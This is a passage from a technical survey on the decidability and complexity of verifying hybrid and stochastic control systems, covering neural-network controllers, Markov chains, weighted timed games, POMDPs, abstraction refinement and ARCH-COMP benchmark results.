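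Siegelmann and Sontag's activation function is a ReLU cut off at 1, so no neuron can output a large integer. The memory has to be stored in fractions, like the stacks in the proof for piecewise-constant derivatives. Siegelmann and Sontag write the stack in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1, so the stack 1, 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. Binary fractions don't work because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, and a network of this kind can only compute continuous functions.

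In this encoding, the fraction x is at most 1/2 if the top symbol is 0 and at least 3/4 if it is 1. Because of this gap, a neuron that computes 4x − 2, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, outputs the top symbol exactly. Removing the top symbol from the example gives 4 × 0.8125 − 3 = 0.25, which represents the remaining stack, 0.

Bournez and colleagues use the same encoding, which avoids large numbers but needs unlimited precision because every removal multiplies any error by 4. An error of one millionth grows to about 1 after ten removals.

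Schilling and other colleagues have also encoded two-counter machines in control systems whose controller is a decision tree, so using a controller that a person can read does not by itself make reachability decidable. The tree's tests have the form x ≤ c for a variable x and a constant c. In discrete time, the tree finds the current line by comparing pc with constants, and tests a counter by checking whether it is at most 0. Each leaf holds the changes to make, such as (1, 1, 0) for INC(0). The plant must add these changes to the state. If it only copied the output, a tree with finitely many leaves could produce only finitely many states, and reachability would be decidable.

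### What an algorithm can still confirm

If a neural-network control system starts in one known state and the plant can be computed exactly, an algorithm can simulate the loop and halt when the system reaches the target. A range of initial states contains infinitely many starting points, so the algorithm has to work with sets of states instead of simulating each one. A ReLU network maps a polyhedron to a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant does too, the algorithm can compute the exact set of states after each pass through the loop.

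Schilling and Zimmermann prove semi-decidability for a larger class of plants using Büchi automata, which are finite automata that read infinite words. They encode a real number as an infinite word made up of its sign and binary digits. An automaton can read the digits of several numbers in parallel and check, for example, whether the third is the sum of the first two, because it only has to track the carry. Marco Sälzer and colleagues had shown that for every ReLU network, some Büchi automaton accepts exactly the network's input-output pairs.

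If another automaton describes the plant, standard constructions combine the two into an automaton for one round of the loop, then for two rounds, and so on. After each round, the algorithm restricts the combined automaton to the initial and target sets and checks whether it accepts any word. If it does, the target is reachable. The initial and target sets can be any sets that an automaton recognizes, including some, such as the natural numbers, that no finite list of linear inequalities describes.

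The class includes plants that switch between modes at fixed control times, with a linear rule for the next state in each mode. Schilling and Zimmermann mention adaptive cruise control as an example. The tank with a network-controlled pump from the first section also belongs to the class. It has a single mode, and its next state is x + u − 3.

Safety is not semi-decidable for this class, because the copying plant belongs to it.

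### One pass through the network

The undecidability depends on the loop. Without it, the question is whether some input in a given polyhedron produces an output in another, which is decidable for ReLU networks. Each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input on. Once we fix which of these each ReLU does, the network is linear, and we can determine whether a suitable input exists by solving a linear program in polynomial time. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations, so we can check them all in finite time. This is rarely practical, since 300 ReLUs allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

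In their 2017 paper on the verification tool Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues stated that the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every instance whose answer is yes has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange agree with the result but find gaps in both halves of the proof.

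To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues used a suitable input as the short proof, but they didn't show that one with few enough digits always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use one bit per ReLU, which records whether it is active, and then solve the resulting linear program. A standard theorem about linear programs bounds the number of digits needed.

The other half reduces 3-SAT to reachability. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "X or Y or not Z", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The example clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − (1 − z)), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The target is for the values of all m clauses to sum to m.

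The network's inputs are real numbers, so the reduction needs a gadget that excludes values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues used ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. This gadget outputs 0 at x = 0.5, so that input passes, although they believed that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 would. Setting every input to 0.5 then satisfies every clause, because three values of 0.5 add up to more than 1, and the reduction produces an instance with a solution even when the formula is unsatisfiable. Sälzer and Lange replace the gadget with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues published a different repair in 2021.

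Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. But the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

Low-precision arithmetic doesn't make it easier to verify a single pass through the network either. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that verifying quantized networks, which store each number in a few bits, is PSPACE-hard when the requirement concerns individual bits.

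### A limited number of passes

If the plant only copies the network's output back to its input, fifty passes through the network are equivalent to one pass through fifty copies of it in a row. Reachability within a fixed number of passes is therefore decidable, although the computation required grows with the number of passes.

Bournez and colleagues determine this complexity for networks of width 4. Reachability within T passes is NP-complete if the input gives T in unary, as T marks, and NEXPTIME-complete if it gives T in binary, where 30 bits can specify a billion passes. With no limit on the number of passes, reachability is undecidable. Approximating the worst output with an error below 1/4 is as hard as reachability in each of the three cases.

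Their proof had to handle the same problem as the 3-SAT reduction, because a range of initial states contains numbers that encode nothing. For example, 0.6 starts with the digit 2 in base 4, which stands for no symbol. The network can't convert such numbers into valid ones before it starts, because any continuous function from a box to the valid encodings is constant. Bournez and colleagues instead use the fourth number of the state to flag invalid digits. On each pass, the network checks the digits it is about to use and raises the fourth number above 0 if any of them isn't 1 or 3. The number never falls again, and the target requires it to be 0.

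### Sigmoid and tanh networks

Many networks use smooth activation functions such as tanh or the sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1). These functions are not piecewise linear, so the argument for ReLU networks does not apply, even to a single pass through the network.

A question about a sigmoid network can be rewritten as a question about exponentials, because y = σ(x) is equivalent to y(eˣ + 1) = eˣ. It could therefore be answered by an algorithm that decides the truth of every statement about real numbers involving addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. Whether such an algorithm exists is Tarski's exponential function problem, which dates from the 1950s. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that one exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true, and *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new proof of this result.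 Without assuming the conjecture, the problem was still open in September 2026, according to *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026).

*Verisig* (2018), which presents a verification tool of the same name, points out that reachability for one pass through a sigmoid network is therefore decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. For networks with one hidden layer, the paper proves decidability without the conjecture, under mild assumptions on the weights.

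Isac and colleagues prove a converse. An algorithm that verifies networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a fourth function, NLReLU, would also solve Tarski's problem. NLReLU is ln(ReLU(x) + 1), and the proof combines it with the inverses of the other two functions. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(x + 1) = ln x,

because all the other logarithms cancel. Logarithms then provide multiplication, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive a and b.

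Few networks use NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues don't yet have a proof without it. Verification of networks with only sigmoid and tanh might therefore be decidable even if Tarski's problem has a negative answer.

These questions no longer arise if we accept a tolerance. *Verisig* observes that the problem becomes decidable once each constraint is relaxed by δ, as in the previous section. Bournez and colleagues prove that a version with a fixed tolerance is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions, even at width 6. Their result covers one pass or a number of passes written in unary. With unlimited passes, the problem can be undecidable even for smooth activation functions, since recurrent sigmoid networks can also simulate Turing machines.

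### Trained networks

Training a controller's weights, rather than choosing them by hand as these proofs do, doesn't avoid the theorem, because a general verification algorithm receives only the finished weights and has to be right whatever they are. Training would help only if it guaranteed some property that the counter-machine networks lack.

Bournez and colleagues suggest studying two properties, neither of which ordinary training guarantees. The first is that a pass never increases the distance between two states. Their own construction violates this, since it multiplies a number by 4 whenever it moves along the tape. They believe, but haven't proved, that without such stretching, reachability within a limited number of passes would be easier than NEXPTIME. The second is that only a few ReLUs can switch between zero and non-zero over the inputs in question. The number that can switch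 largely determines how long exact solvers take in practice.

Still, engineers don't train controllers to be hard to verify. A counter machine must keep exact counts, but a good controller usually reduces the effect of the plant's starting state over time. In the tank from the first section, the network and the drain together change any level x between 12 and 20 cm to 0.5x + 7 cm after one second. The new level is between 13 and 17 cm, so a level that starts between 12 and 20 cm is still in that range at every later control step.

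A larger trained network rarely allows such a short argument. Even when the network has a single neuron, deciding whether a control loop always settles at its equilibrium is NP-hard in general, according to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025). Bournez and colleagues caution that their worst-case results don't by themselves explain how solvers behave on trained networks. Many tools avoid the undecidable question by fixing a time limit in advance. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, includes the limit in its definition of a neural feedback system.

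## Are probabilities and other quantities easier to compute than yes-or-no answers?

The previous sections covered whether a system can reach a bad state. Often it can, because sensors fail and valves stick, so an engineer wants to know how likely it is to do so. For a model with finitely many states and known probabilities, this is a routine calculation. For hybrid systems in general, no algorithm can compute the probability or even estimate it roughly.

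### Finite Markov chains

A Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Suppose a pump has three states: running, overflowed and shut down. In each hour of running, it causes an overflow with probability 0.02, shuts down safely with probability 0.08 and otherwise keeps running. Once it has overflowed or shut down, it stays in that state.

Let p be the probability that a running pump eventually causes an overflow. This probability is 1 once the overflow has happened and 0 after a safe shutdown, so

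p = 0.9p + 0.02 · 1 + 0.08 · 0,

which gives p = 0.2. The expected running time T follows in the same way from T = 1 + 0.9T, so it is 10 hours.

A larger chain has one linear equation per state. The equation for the shut-down state would be s = s, which is true for any number, so the algorithm first finds all states from which the target is unreachable and sets their probabilities to 0. The remaining equations have exactly one solution.

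A Markov decision process adds choices, such as whether to inspect the pump each hour. A computer can find the highest probability of reaching a target by solving a linear program, which takes polynomial time (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*).

### Why even a rough estimate is impossible

The clock automaton that simulates a two-counter program has essentially one run. We can treat the automaton as a stochastic system in which this run has probability 1. The probability of reaching the STOP mode is then 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't.

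Suppose an algorithm could always compute this probability with an error of at most 0.49. An answer of 0.51 or more would mean that the program halts, and an answer of 0.49 or less would mean that it doesn't. The algorithm would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for any error bound below 1/2. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 1/2, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller bound.

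The neural-network loop in the previous section also has a single run, so the argument applies to it as well.

### Random delays

These examples are random only in a technical sense, but real randomness need not disrupt the simulation. Bouyer, Brihaye and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* for hybrid systems in which every delay has a continuous distribution, so the probability that a jump happens at any particular moment is zero.

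The proof, in the full version of their paper, adapts Henzinger and Raskin's idea of storing a counter in a window instead of as an exact value. Four variables, x₁ to x₄, represent one counter. If the counter is n, the gaps x₂ − x₁ and x₄ − x₃ both lie strictly between 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ and 1/2ⁿ, and the second gap is larger. The gaps start at 5/8 and 7/8, which represent 0.

To add 1, the system raises x₁ and x₃ at rate 3 and x₂ and x₄ at rate 1. Both gaps shrink at rate 2, so the first closes after 5/16 time units and the second after 7/16. Between these two times, the system makes two jumps at random moments, and other variables record when they happened. Both recorded times are between 1/4 and 1/2, so they represent 1. A second stage copies these times back into the original variables.

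Chance determines the exact values but never which instruction comes next, so the probability of reaching the target is still 0 or 1. Approximating that probability with any error below 1/2 is still undecidable.

### Noise of a fixed size

The random delays in this proof come from intervals that shrink as the counter grows, whereas the noise in a real sensor doesn't shrink this way.

Noise of a fixed size does destroy such constructions. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012) shows that even a small amount of noise prevents a dynamical system from simulating arbitrary Turing machines and makes the system's invariant measures computable. An invariant measure describes long-run behaviour, such as the share of time a temperature spends above 80 degrees. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019)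 extends the computability result to all compact systems (roughly, those with bounded variables), including infinite-dimensional ones. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), analog neural networks with Gaussian noise and bounded values can't even recognize every pattern that a finite automaton can.

So the objection that real noise destroys the simulation is correct for this kind of noise. But long-run statistics don't answer the reachability question, which can become trivial under such noise. If Gaussian noise disturbs every variable at every step and the variables stay in a bounded range, each step has at least some fixed chance of landing in any given bad region. Over unlimited time, the system reaches that region with probability 1, whether the design is good or bad. It is more useful to compute how often the system fails and how likely it is to fail within a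 given period.

### Decisive systems

In *Decisive Markov Chains*, Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr (2007) identify a property, decisiveness, that allows an algorithm to approximate reachability probabilities in many infinite systems. A Markov chain is decisive for a target if, with probability 1, it eventually reaches either the target or a state with no path to the target.

The algorithm follows all paths for n steps. The probability of having reached the target by then is a lower bound on the answer. The upper bound is 1 minus the probability of having reached a state from which the target is unreachable. In the pump example, the two bounds differ by 0.9ⁿ, the probability that the pump is still running. After 44 hours they are about 0.198 and 0.208.

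The bounds always converge in a decisive chain. Bouyer and colleagues use a random walk on the natural numbers to show how they can fail to converge in a chain that is not decisive. The walk starts at 1, moves up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3, and has 0 as its target. It reaches 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise drifts upward forever. Because 0 is reachable from every state, the upper bound stays at 1 instead of converging to 1/2. If the walk moves up with probability 1/2 or less, it reaches 0 with probability 1, so the chain is decisive.

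All finite Markov chains are decisive, and so are models of communication channels that randomly lose messages. Turing machines whose memory cells change at random are also decisive if the target is a set of control states. In such a machine, the probability of reaching the target from any state is either 0 or at least some fixed positive number, so it can't keep falling towards 0 as it does in the drifting walk.

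But decisiveness alone is not enough. The random-delay system that simulates a counter machine is decisive, since it either reaches the target with probability 1 or can never reach it. If the machine doesn't halt, the target is unreachable from the initial state. The algorithm must recognize this to compute the upper bound, which would require solving the halting problem.

Bouyer and colleagues obtain a decidable class by requiring every cycle of modes to contain a jump that redraws all variables from a fixed distribution. If polynomials describe the flows, guards and resets, and the distributions meet some mild conditions, an algorithm can decide whether the probability of reaching the target is 0 and whether it is 1. With further assumptions about computing the probabilities of short paths, the algorithm can also approximate probabilities between 0 and 1. This class is the stochastic counterpart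 of the o-minimal automata described earlier and has the same drawback for physical models.

Even for a decisive system, the number of steps needed for a given precision may not be known in advance. In *Quantitative Reachability Properties Beyond Decisiveness*, Faure, Finkel and Ye (2026) compute a sufficient number beforehand for several classes of systems, including channels that lose messages. This number grows at most logarithmically in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The number of steps for the pump also grows logarithmically, from 44 for an error below 0.01 to 88 for an error below 0.0001.

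### Costs, with and without an opponent

Engineers also want to know costs, such as the least energy a robot needs to finish a task. A weighted timed automaton adds to a timed automaton a cost per unit of time in each mode and a fixed cost for each jump. An algorithm can compute the minimum cost of reaching a target. For a fixed sequence of jumps, the total cost is a linear function of the delays, and the guards compare clocks with whole numbers. The minimum is therefore at whole-number delays, or arbitrarily close to them if a guard is strict, so the algorithm only has to search a finite graph.

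In a weighted timed game, an opponent controls some of the modes and represents an environment that the controller can't influence. The value of the game is the lowest cost that the controller can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, whatever the opponent does.

Suppose a clock starts at 0 and the controller waits for t minutes, with t at most 1, in a mode that costs 2 per minute. The opponent can then end the game for a further cost of 1, for a total of 2t + 1. Or it can make the controller wait until the clock reaches 1 in a mode that costs 4 per minute, for a total of 4 − 2t. The opponent chooses the larger total, so the controller does best by making the two totals equal, with t = 3/4 and a cost of 2.5. If the controller could make both choices, it would end the game immediately, with t = 0 and a total cost of 1.

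The opponent thus forces the controller to use a precise fraction, and there is no limit to the fractions a long game can force. Patricia Bouyer, Samy Jaziri and Nicolas Markey proved in 2015 that no algorithm can decide whether a game with three or more clocks has a value of at most a given number. The problem is decidable for games with one clock. The two-clock case was open until 2025, when *(Un)Decidability of Two-Clock Weighted Timed Games*, by Guilmant, Ouaknine and colleagues, proved it undecidable, even with non-negative weights and a time limit.

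In their proof, the controller simulates a two-counter machine. At the start of each instruction, one clock should have the value

x = 1 − 1/(2ᶜ3ᵈ5ⁿ),

where c and d are the counters and n is the number of steps so far. To add 1 to c, the controller must wait for exactly nine tenths of 1 − x. Two increments from the start take x from 0 to 0.9 and then to 0.99. After each delay, the opponent may end the game with a penalty proportional to the error, so cheating doesn't pay.

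The controller can leave the simulation at any time for a total cost of 64 + (1 − x). If the program never halts, the controller can continue until x is arbitrarily close to 1, so the value is at most 64. If the program halts after N steps, the controller must leave by then or simulate the program incorrectly, and the value is at least 64 + 11/(12 · 30⁵ᴺ). Deciding whether the value is at most 64 would therefore decide whether the program halts.

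The excess over 64 can be tiny (the guaranteed amount is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for N = 2), so this proof leaves open whether an algorithm can approximate the value. Guilmant and Ouaknine showed separately that no algorithm can do this for weighted timed games in general. But Vialard and Ouaknine (2026), in *Approximating the Value of Time-Bounded Weighted Timed Games*, prove that approximation is possible if every play has a time limit. Then a small change in the clocks changes the value only by a proportional amount, so a step-by-step calculation converges at a known rate.

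For time-limited games, an approximate number is easier to compute than a yes-or-no answer about a threshold. The known algorithm is far from practical, since its running time is bounded only by four nested exponentials.

### When the controller can't see the state

Verification becomes undecidable even for a system with finitely many states if the controller can't observe the state. In the extreme case, the controller has no sensors and must choose its sequence of actions in advance. Such a system is equivalent to a probabilistic finite automaton, which reads a word and changes state at random, with probabilities that depend on each letter. The emptiness problem asks whether any word leads to an accepting state with probability above a given threshold λ.

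In symbols, each letter i has a matrix Mᵢ of transition probabilities, π is the starting distribution, and the vector f marks the accepting states. The question is whether some sequence of letters satisfies

πᵀ Mᵢ₁ Mᵢ₂ ⋯ Mᵢₘ f > λ.

Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved this problem undecidable in 1969. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) shows that it is undecidable even for a single seven-state automaton in which only the starting distribution varies.

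The proof uses the Post correspondence problem, a well-known undecidable puzzle. Given a list of pairs of words, the task is to choose a sequence of pairs, with repetition allowed, so that joining the first words gives the same string as joining the second words. For example, with the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), choosing the first pair and then the second gives "aba" both times.

Rote writes the two letters as 11 and 12 and stores the joined words v and w as decimal fractions in a matrix. Multiplying two matrices joins their words. The product yields the number

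−(0.v − 0.w)² + 10^(−2|v|)/99,

where |v| is the number of digits in v. If the words are equal, this is a small positive number. If they differ, it is negative. For 11 and 12, it is about −0.0001 + 0.000001. Further steps turn the matrices into genuine transition probabilities and the threshold from 0 into 1/7.

The automaton has only seven states, but the probabilities of being in them are real numbers, which can encode words of any length. A clock's value can encode a counter of any size in a similar way.

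Most controllers have some sensors. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the controller receives only observations, which may be noisy. The controller keeps track of a belief, which is the probability of each possible state. Even a system with two states has infinitely many possible beliefs. Suppose a tank is equally likely to be full or not, and a sensor is right 80 percent of the time. One "full" reading raises the belief that the tank is full to 0.8, and a second independent one raises it to about 0.94.

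A 1989 proof by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton implies that no algorithm can tell whether the highest probability of reaching a target is above 2/3 or below 1/3, as Fijalkow and colleagues explain. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Condon concluded in 2003 that no algorithm can approximate this probability even to within 1/3.

Learned components often work from partial information. A network that steers by camera receives images rather than positions, and different positions can produce the same image. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) suggests treating AI modules, which are known only by their inputs and outputs, as partially observed Markov models.

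The undecidability applies to finding the best controller, though, not to evaluating a given one. A finite POMDP combined with a fixed finite-memory controller is a finite Markov chain, so its exact failure probability can be computed by solving linear equations. A recurrent network with real-valued memory doesn't reduce to a finite chain in this way.

The difficulty also depends on the designer's goal. Fijalkow and colleagues cite a 2025 result that an algorithm can approximate, for every POMDP, the highest probability of avoiding bad states forever. The problem is therefore easier for a robot that only has to avoid collisions than for one that must also reach its destination with no deadline.

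Reachability is also tractable if the controller doesn't lose information. Fijalkow and colleagues give an approximation algorithm for POMDPs in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so a controller that learns the state knows it from then on. An example is a robot that always sees its own position but doesn't know which of several fixed environments it is in. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) studies models in which every action has a fixed minimum chance of revealing the true state.

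For other POMDPs, the tools PRISM and Storm compute correct lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching a target, but these bounds are not guaranteed to converge.

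## How can a simpler model stand in for an undecidable one?

No algorithm can analyse every linear hybrid automaton, but engineers can replace a hard model with a simpler one. If the simpler model has every behaviour of the original, and possibly others, then proving it safe also proves the original safe. Such a model is called an over-approximation, and building one is called abstraction.

### Simulation relations

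Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, in *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, define an abstraction by a function α that assigns an abstract state to each state of the original system. The function must meet two conditions:

- It assigns an initial abstract state to every initial state.
- If the original system can step from s to t, the abstract model can step from α(s) to α(t).

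A relation that links one original state to several abstract ones works too. The general name for such a link is a simulation relation.

An abstract state is bad if it covers a bad state. Suppose the original system has a run s₀, s₁, …, sₘ that ends in a bad state. By the two conditions, α(s₀), α(s₁), …, α(sₘ) is a run of the abstract model, and it also ends in a bad state. So if the abstract model has no run that ends in a bad state, neither does the original.

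The reverse doesn't hold, because the abstract model may reach a bad state that the original system can't. Suppose a tank starts at 12 cm and only ever drains, and an alarm goes off at 18 cm. If a single abstract state covers all levels from 10 to 20 cm, it contains both 12 and 18, so the abstract model has a run in which the alarm goes off, although the real water level never rises. A run that leads to a bad state but matches no run of the original system is called a spurious counterexample.

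### One step by hand

No linear hybrid automaton can exactly express the law ẋ = −x, where x is the level of a leaking tank. While the level is between 1 and 2, its rate of change is between −2 and −1. We can therefore replace the law with a rule that allows any rate in that range, and every real trajectory will obey the new rule.

The real level starts at 2 and follows 2e⁻ᵗ, so it falls to 1 after ln 2 (about 0.693) time units. In the abstract model, the fall can take from 0.5 time units, at a constant rate of −2, to 1 time unit.

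Suppose a controller needs at least 0.6 time units to react before the level reaches 1. The real tank gives it enough time, but the abstract model has a run that takes only 0.5. This counterexample is spurious, because the real rate is −2 only at the very top. Splitting the range at 1.5 helps. The rate is then between −2 and −1.5 in the upper half and between −1.5 and −1 in the lower half. More pieces give tighter times:

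| Equal pieces | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 0.635 | 0.760 |
| 8 | 0.663 | 0.725 |

With n pieces the gap is 1/(2n), and four pieces are enough to prove the requirement. If the controller needed exactly ln 2 time units, no number of pieces would be enough, because the shortest abstract time is always slightly below the true one. A requirement of exactly ln 2 is fragile in the sense discussed earlier.

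Henzinger and Ho, in *Algorithmic Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems*, call this kind of replacement the rate translation. They also give a clock translation, which replaces the level with a clock. For a tank that starts draining from level 2, x ≤ 1 is equivalent to t ≥ ln 2, so the translation is exact, but it requires a known starting level. Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi describe a related over-approximation for nonlinear systems, the linear phase-portrait approximation.

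With one variable, every jump between pieces happens at a known value, so the abstract model is an initialized rectangular automaton and reachability is decidable. With two variables, y can be anywhere in its range when a jump happens at a known value of x. Keeping the automaton initialized may then require the jump to reset y to an arbitrary value in that range, which adds further behaviours that the real system lacks.

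### Letting counterexamples choose the splits

Somebody still has to decide where to split. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, takes this decision from the spurious counterexamples:

1. Build a coarse abstract model.
2. Search it for a run to a bad state. If there is none, report that the system is safe.
3. Follow that run in the original system, computing at each step which states are really reachable. If they include a bad state at the end, report that the system is unsafe.
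4. Otherwise the set of reachable states becomes empty at some step. Split the abstract states along the run into reachable and unreachable parts, delete the impossible step, and return to step 2.

Clarke and colleagues try this on a car that drives at speed 2 along a road between x = −1 and x = 1, with a canal at x = −2. The car starts anywhere on the road, heading up to 45 degrees to either side. If it crosses the left edge, a controller turns it right at 45 degrees per time unit until it is back on the road, then turns it left for half as long to straighten it. The controller handles the right edge the same way.

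The initial abstract model has one state per mode, plus a separate one for the initial states, and ignores positions and angles. In its first counterexample, the car drives from the road over the left edge into the canal. The car can cross the edge, so the algorithm splits the state for the left border into a reachable part and the rest. The car cannot reach the canal from the reachable part, because even a car that crosses at 45 degrees is parallel to the road again after one time unit, at about x = −1.75. The algorithm therefore deletes the step into the canal.

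In the next counterexample, the car leaves the road on the right, overcorrects, crosses the left edge and ends up in the canal. This counterexample fails too, because the correction is over by the time the car reaches x = 0.25.

Computing reachable states usually takes the most time, so Clarke and colleagues start with a faster test that finds how close any trajectory comes to the next set. They compute enclosing polyhedra only if this test doesn't rule the step out. Both methods over-approximate, so a verdict of "safe" remains correct, but the algorithm may fail to refute a spurious counterexample. Clarke and colleagues argue that if this happens with tight polyhedra, the system's margin of safety is probably very slim and it may be better to redesign it. This is good advice for a new design, but it doesn't help much when certifying an existing system.

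### Why refinement may never stop

Each round of refinement removes at least one counterexample, but an infinite state space can have infinitely many, and there may be no finite abstract model that proves the requirement. No refinement method avoids these problems for all linear hybrid automata, because reachability is undecidable for them.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the problem with a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter. The goal is to turn the string MI into MU using four rules: add a U after a final I, double everything after the M, replace III with U, or delete UU. If the algorithm computes successors exactly, it refines forever. A cruder calculation that tracks only the number of I's modulo 3 settles the question after one refinement. The remainder starts at 1, doubling turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 1, and the other rules don't change it. It is never 0, so MU, which has no I's, is unreachable.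 This solution depended on somebody thinking to count the I's modulo 3.

*Hybrid Automata-based CEGAR for Rectangular Hybrid Systems* (Prabhakar, Duggirala and colleagues, 2013) abstracts a rectangular automaton into initialized rectangular automata, rather than finite graphs, by merging modes, dropping variables and rescaling others. Its CEGAR loop always halts if the original automaton is initialized or unsafe, but may run forever on a safe automaton that isn't initialized.

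Prabhakar and colleagues needed a different notion of counterexample for their proof. An abstract hybrid automaton has uncountably many runs, so an algorithm that refuted them one at a time might never finish. They therefore treat a whole path of modes and jumps as one counterexample and check all the runs along it together. Their tool, Hare, was about as fast as HyTech overall and a couple of orders of magnitude faster on some examples. Another tool, VeriLHyS, strengthens a discrete abstraction with certificates, which a later section explains.

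### Predicates, grids and hybridization

Predicate abstraction builds the abstract states from yes-or-no conditions. For the car, the conditions "left of the road", "right of the road" and "heading left" have eight combinations, of which six are possible. Refinement adds conditions, and k conditions give up to 2ᵏ abstract states. Because the conditions can closely match the requirement, a few well-chosen ones may be enough.

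A uniform grid is easier to design, but its number of cells grows faster with the number of variables. Splitting each variable's range into ten intervals gives 100 cells for two variables and ten million for seven. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that this tiling often limits how many variables abstraction-based methods can handle.

A better approximation inside each cell can reduce the number of cells needed. *Hybridization methods for the analysis of nonlinear systems* (Asarin, Dang and Girard, 2007) describes hybridization, which gives each cell a simpler law with a guaranteed error bound. Take ẋ = −x² on the range from 1 to 2. A band of constant rates would have to run from −4 to −1. The line 2 − 3x agrees with −x² at both ends and is at most 0.25 below it in between, so ẋ = 2 − 3x + u, with u between 0 and 0.25, covers every real trajectory in this range. Halving the cell cuts this error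 to a quarter but only roughly halves the width of a constant band.

The result is a hybrid system with linear dynamics, and tools such as SpaceEx can over-approximate its reachable states. *Scalable static hybridization methods for analysis of nonlinear systems* reports such analyses for nonlinear models with up to six variables. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of variables, so *Constructing Verification Models of Nonlinear Simulink Systems via Syntactic Hybridization* proposes breaking the dynamics into parts before dividing up the state space.

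### Grids for random systems

Suppose random inflow disturbs the tank with the network-controlled pump from the first section. When the level x is between 12 and 20 cm, the next level is 0.5x + 7 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm. How likely is the level to stay in that range for N seconds?

We can divide the range into cells of width δ and use the midpoint of each cell to calculate the probability of moving from it to every other cell. This gives a finite Markov chain, or a Markov decision process if a controller chooses among several inputs. A tool such as PRISM or Storm can then do the calculation.

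The midpoint differs from the true level by at most δ/2, which shifts the mean of the next level by at most δ/4. Shifting this Gaussian distribution by d changes the probability of any event by at most about 0.4d. Each step therefore adds at most 0.1δ to the error, and N steps add at most 0.1Nδ. More generally, the bound has the form N·K·δ, where K reflects how quickly the distribution of the next state changes with the current one. To keep the error bound at 0.01 over 60 seconds, δ must be 1/600 cm, or 4,800 cells. At the same resolution, two tanks would need 23 million cells and three about 110 billion.

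Abate describes two ways of using such an error bound, one of which is to tighten the requirement. If the tank must stay in range with probability 0.95 and the error is at most 0.01, the finite model has to achieve 0.96.

The other is to include the error in the model by using an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. For example, from a level between 14 and 15 cm, the mean of the next level is between 14 and 14.5 cm, so the probability that the next level is also between 14 and 15 cm is between 0.341 and 0.383. The analysis uses the worst probabilities in these ranges for its lower bound and the best for its upper bound.

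The gap between the two bounds can become large. If each step is safe with a probability between 0.95 and 0.98, ten steps are safe with a probability between 0.60 and 0.82. After a hundred steps, the bounds are 0.006 and 0.13, so the lower one is too small to be a useful guarantee of safety.

### Results from ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents the results for stochastic models. These are the latest results in this category, since the table of contents for the next year's proceedings, *ARCH26* (EasyChair, 2026), lists no stochastic-models report.

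Results from IntervalMDP.jl, a tool that uses interval abstractions, show how the method performs as the number of variables grows. For each system, the tool designs a controller and bounds the probability that the controlled system meets its requirement. The table averages these bounds over all cells, except in the last two rows, where the lower bound applies to every cell.

| System | Variables | Cells | Lower bound | Gap to upper bound |
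|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, reach a target | 2 | 441 | 0.9999 | 0.00007 |
| Robot, also avoid an obstacle | 2 | 1,681 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2,500 | 0.292 | 0.637 |
| Anaesthesia | 3 | 4,800 | 0.343 | 0.657 |
| Building temperature | 4 | 1,225 | 0.062 | 0.247 |
| Building temperature | 7 | 4,915,200 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | above 0.9999 |
| Vehicle | 7 | 157,500 | 0 | – |

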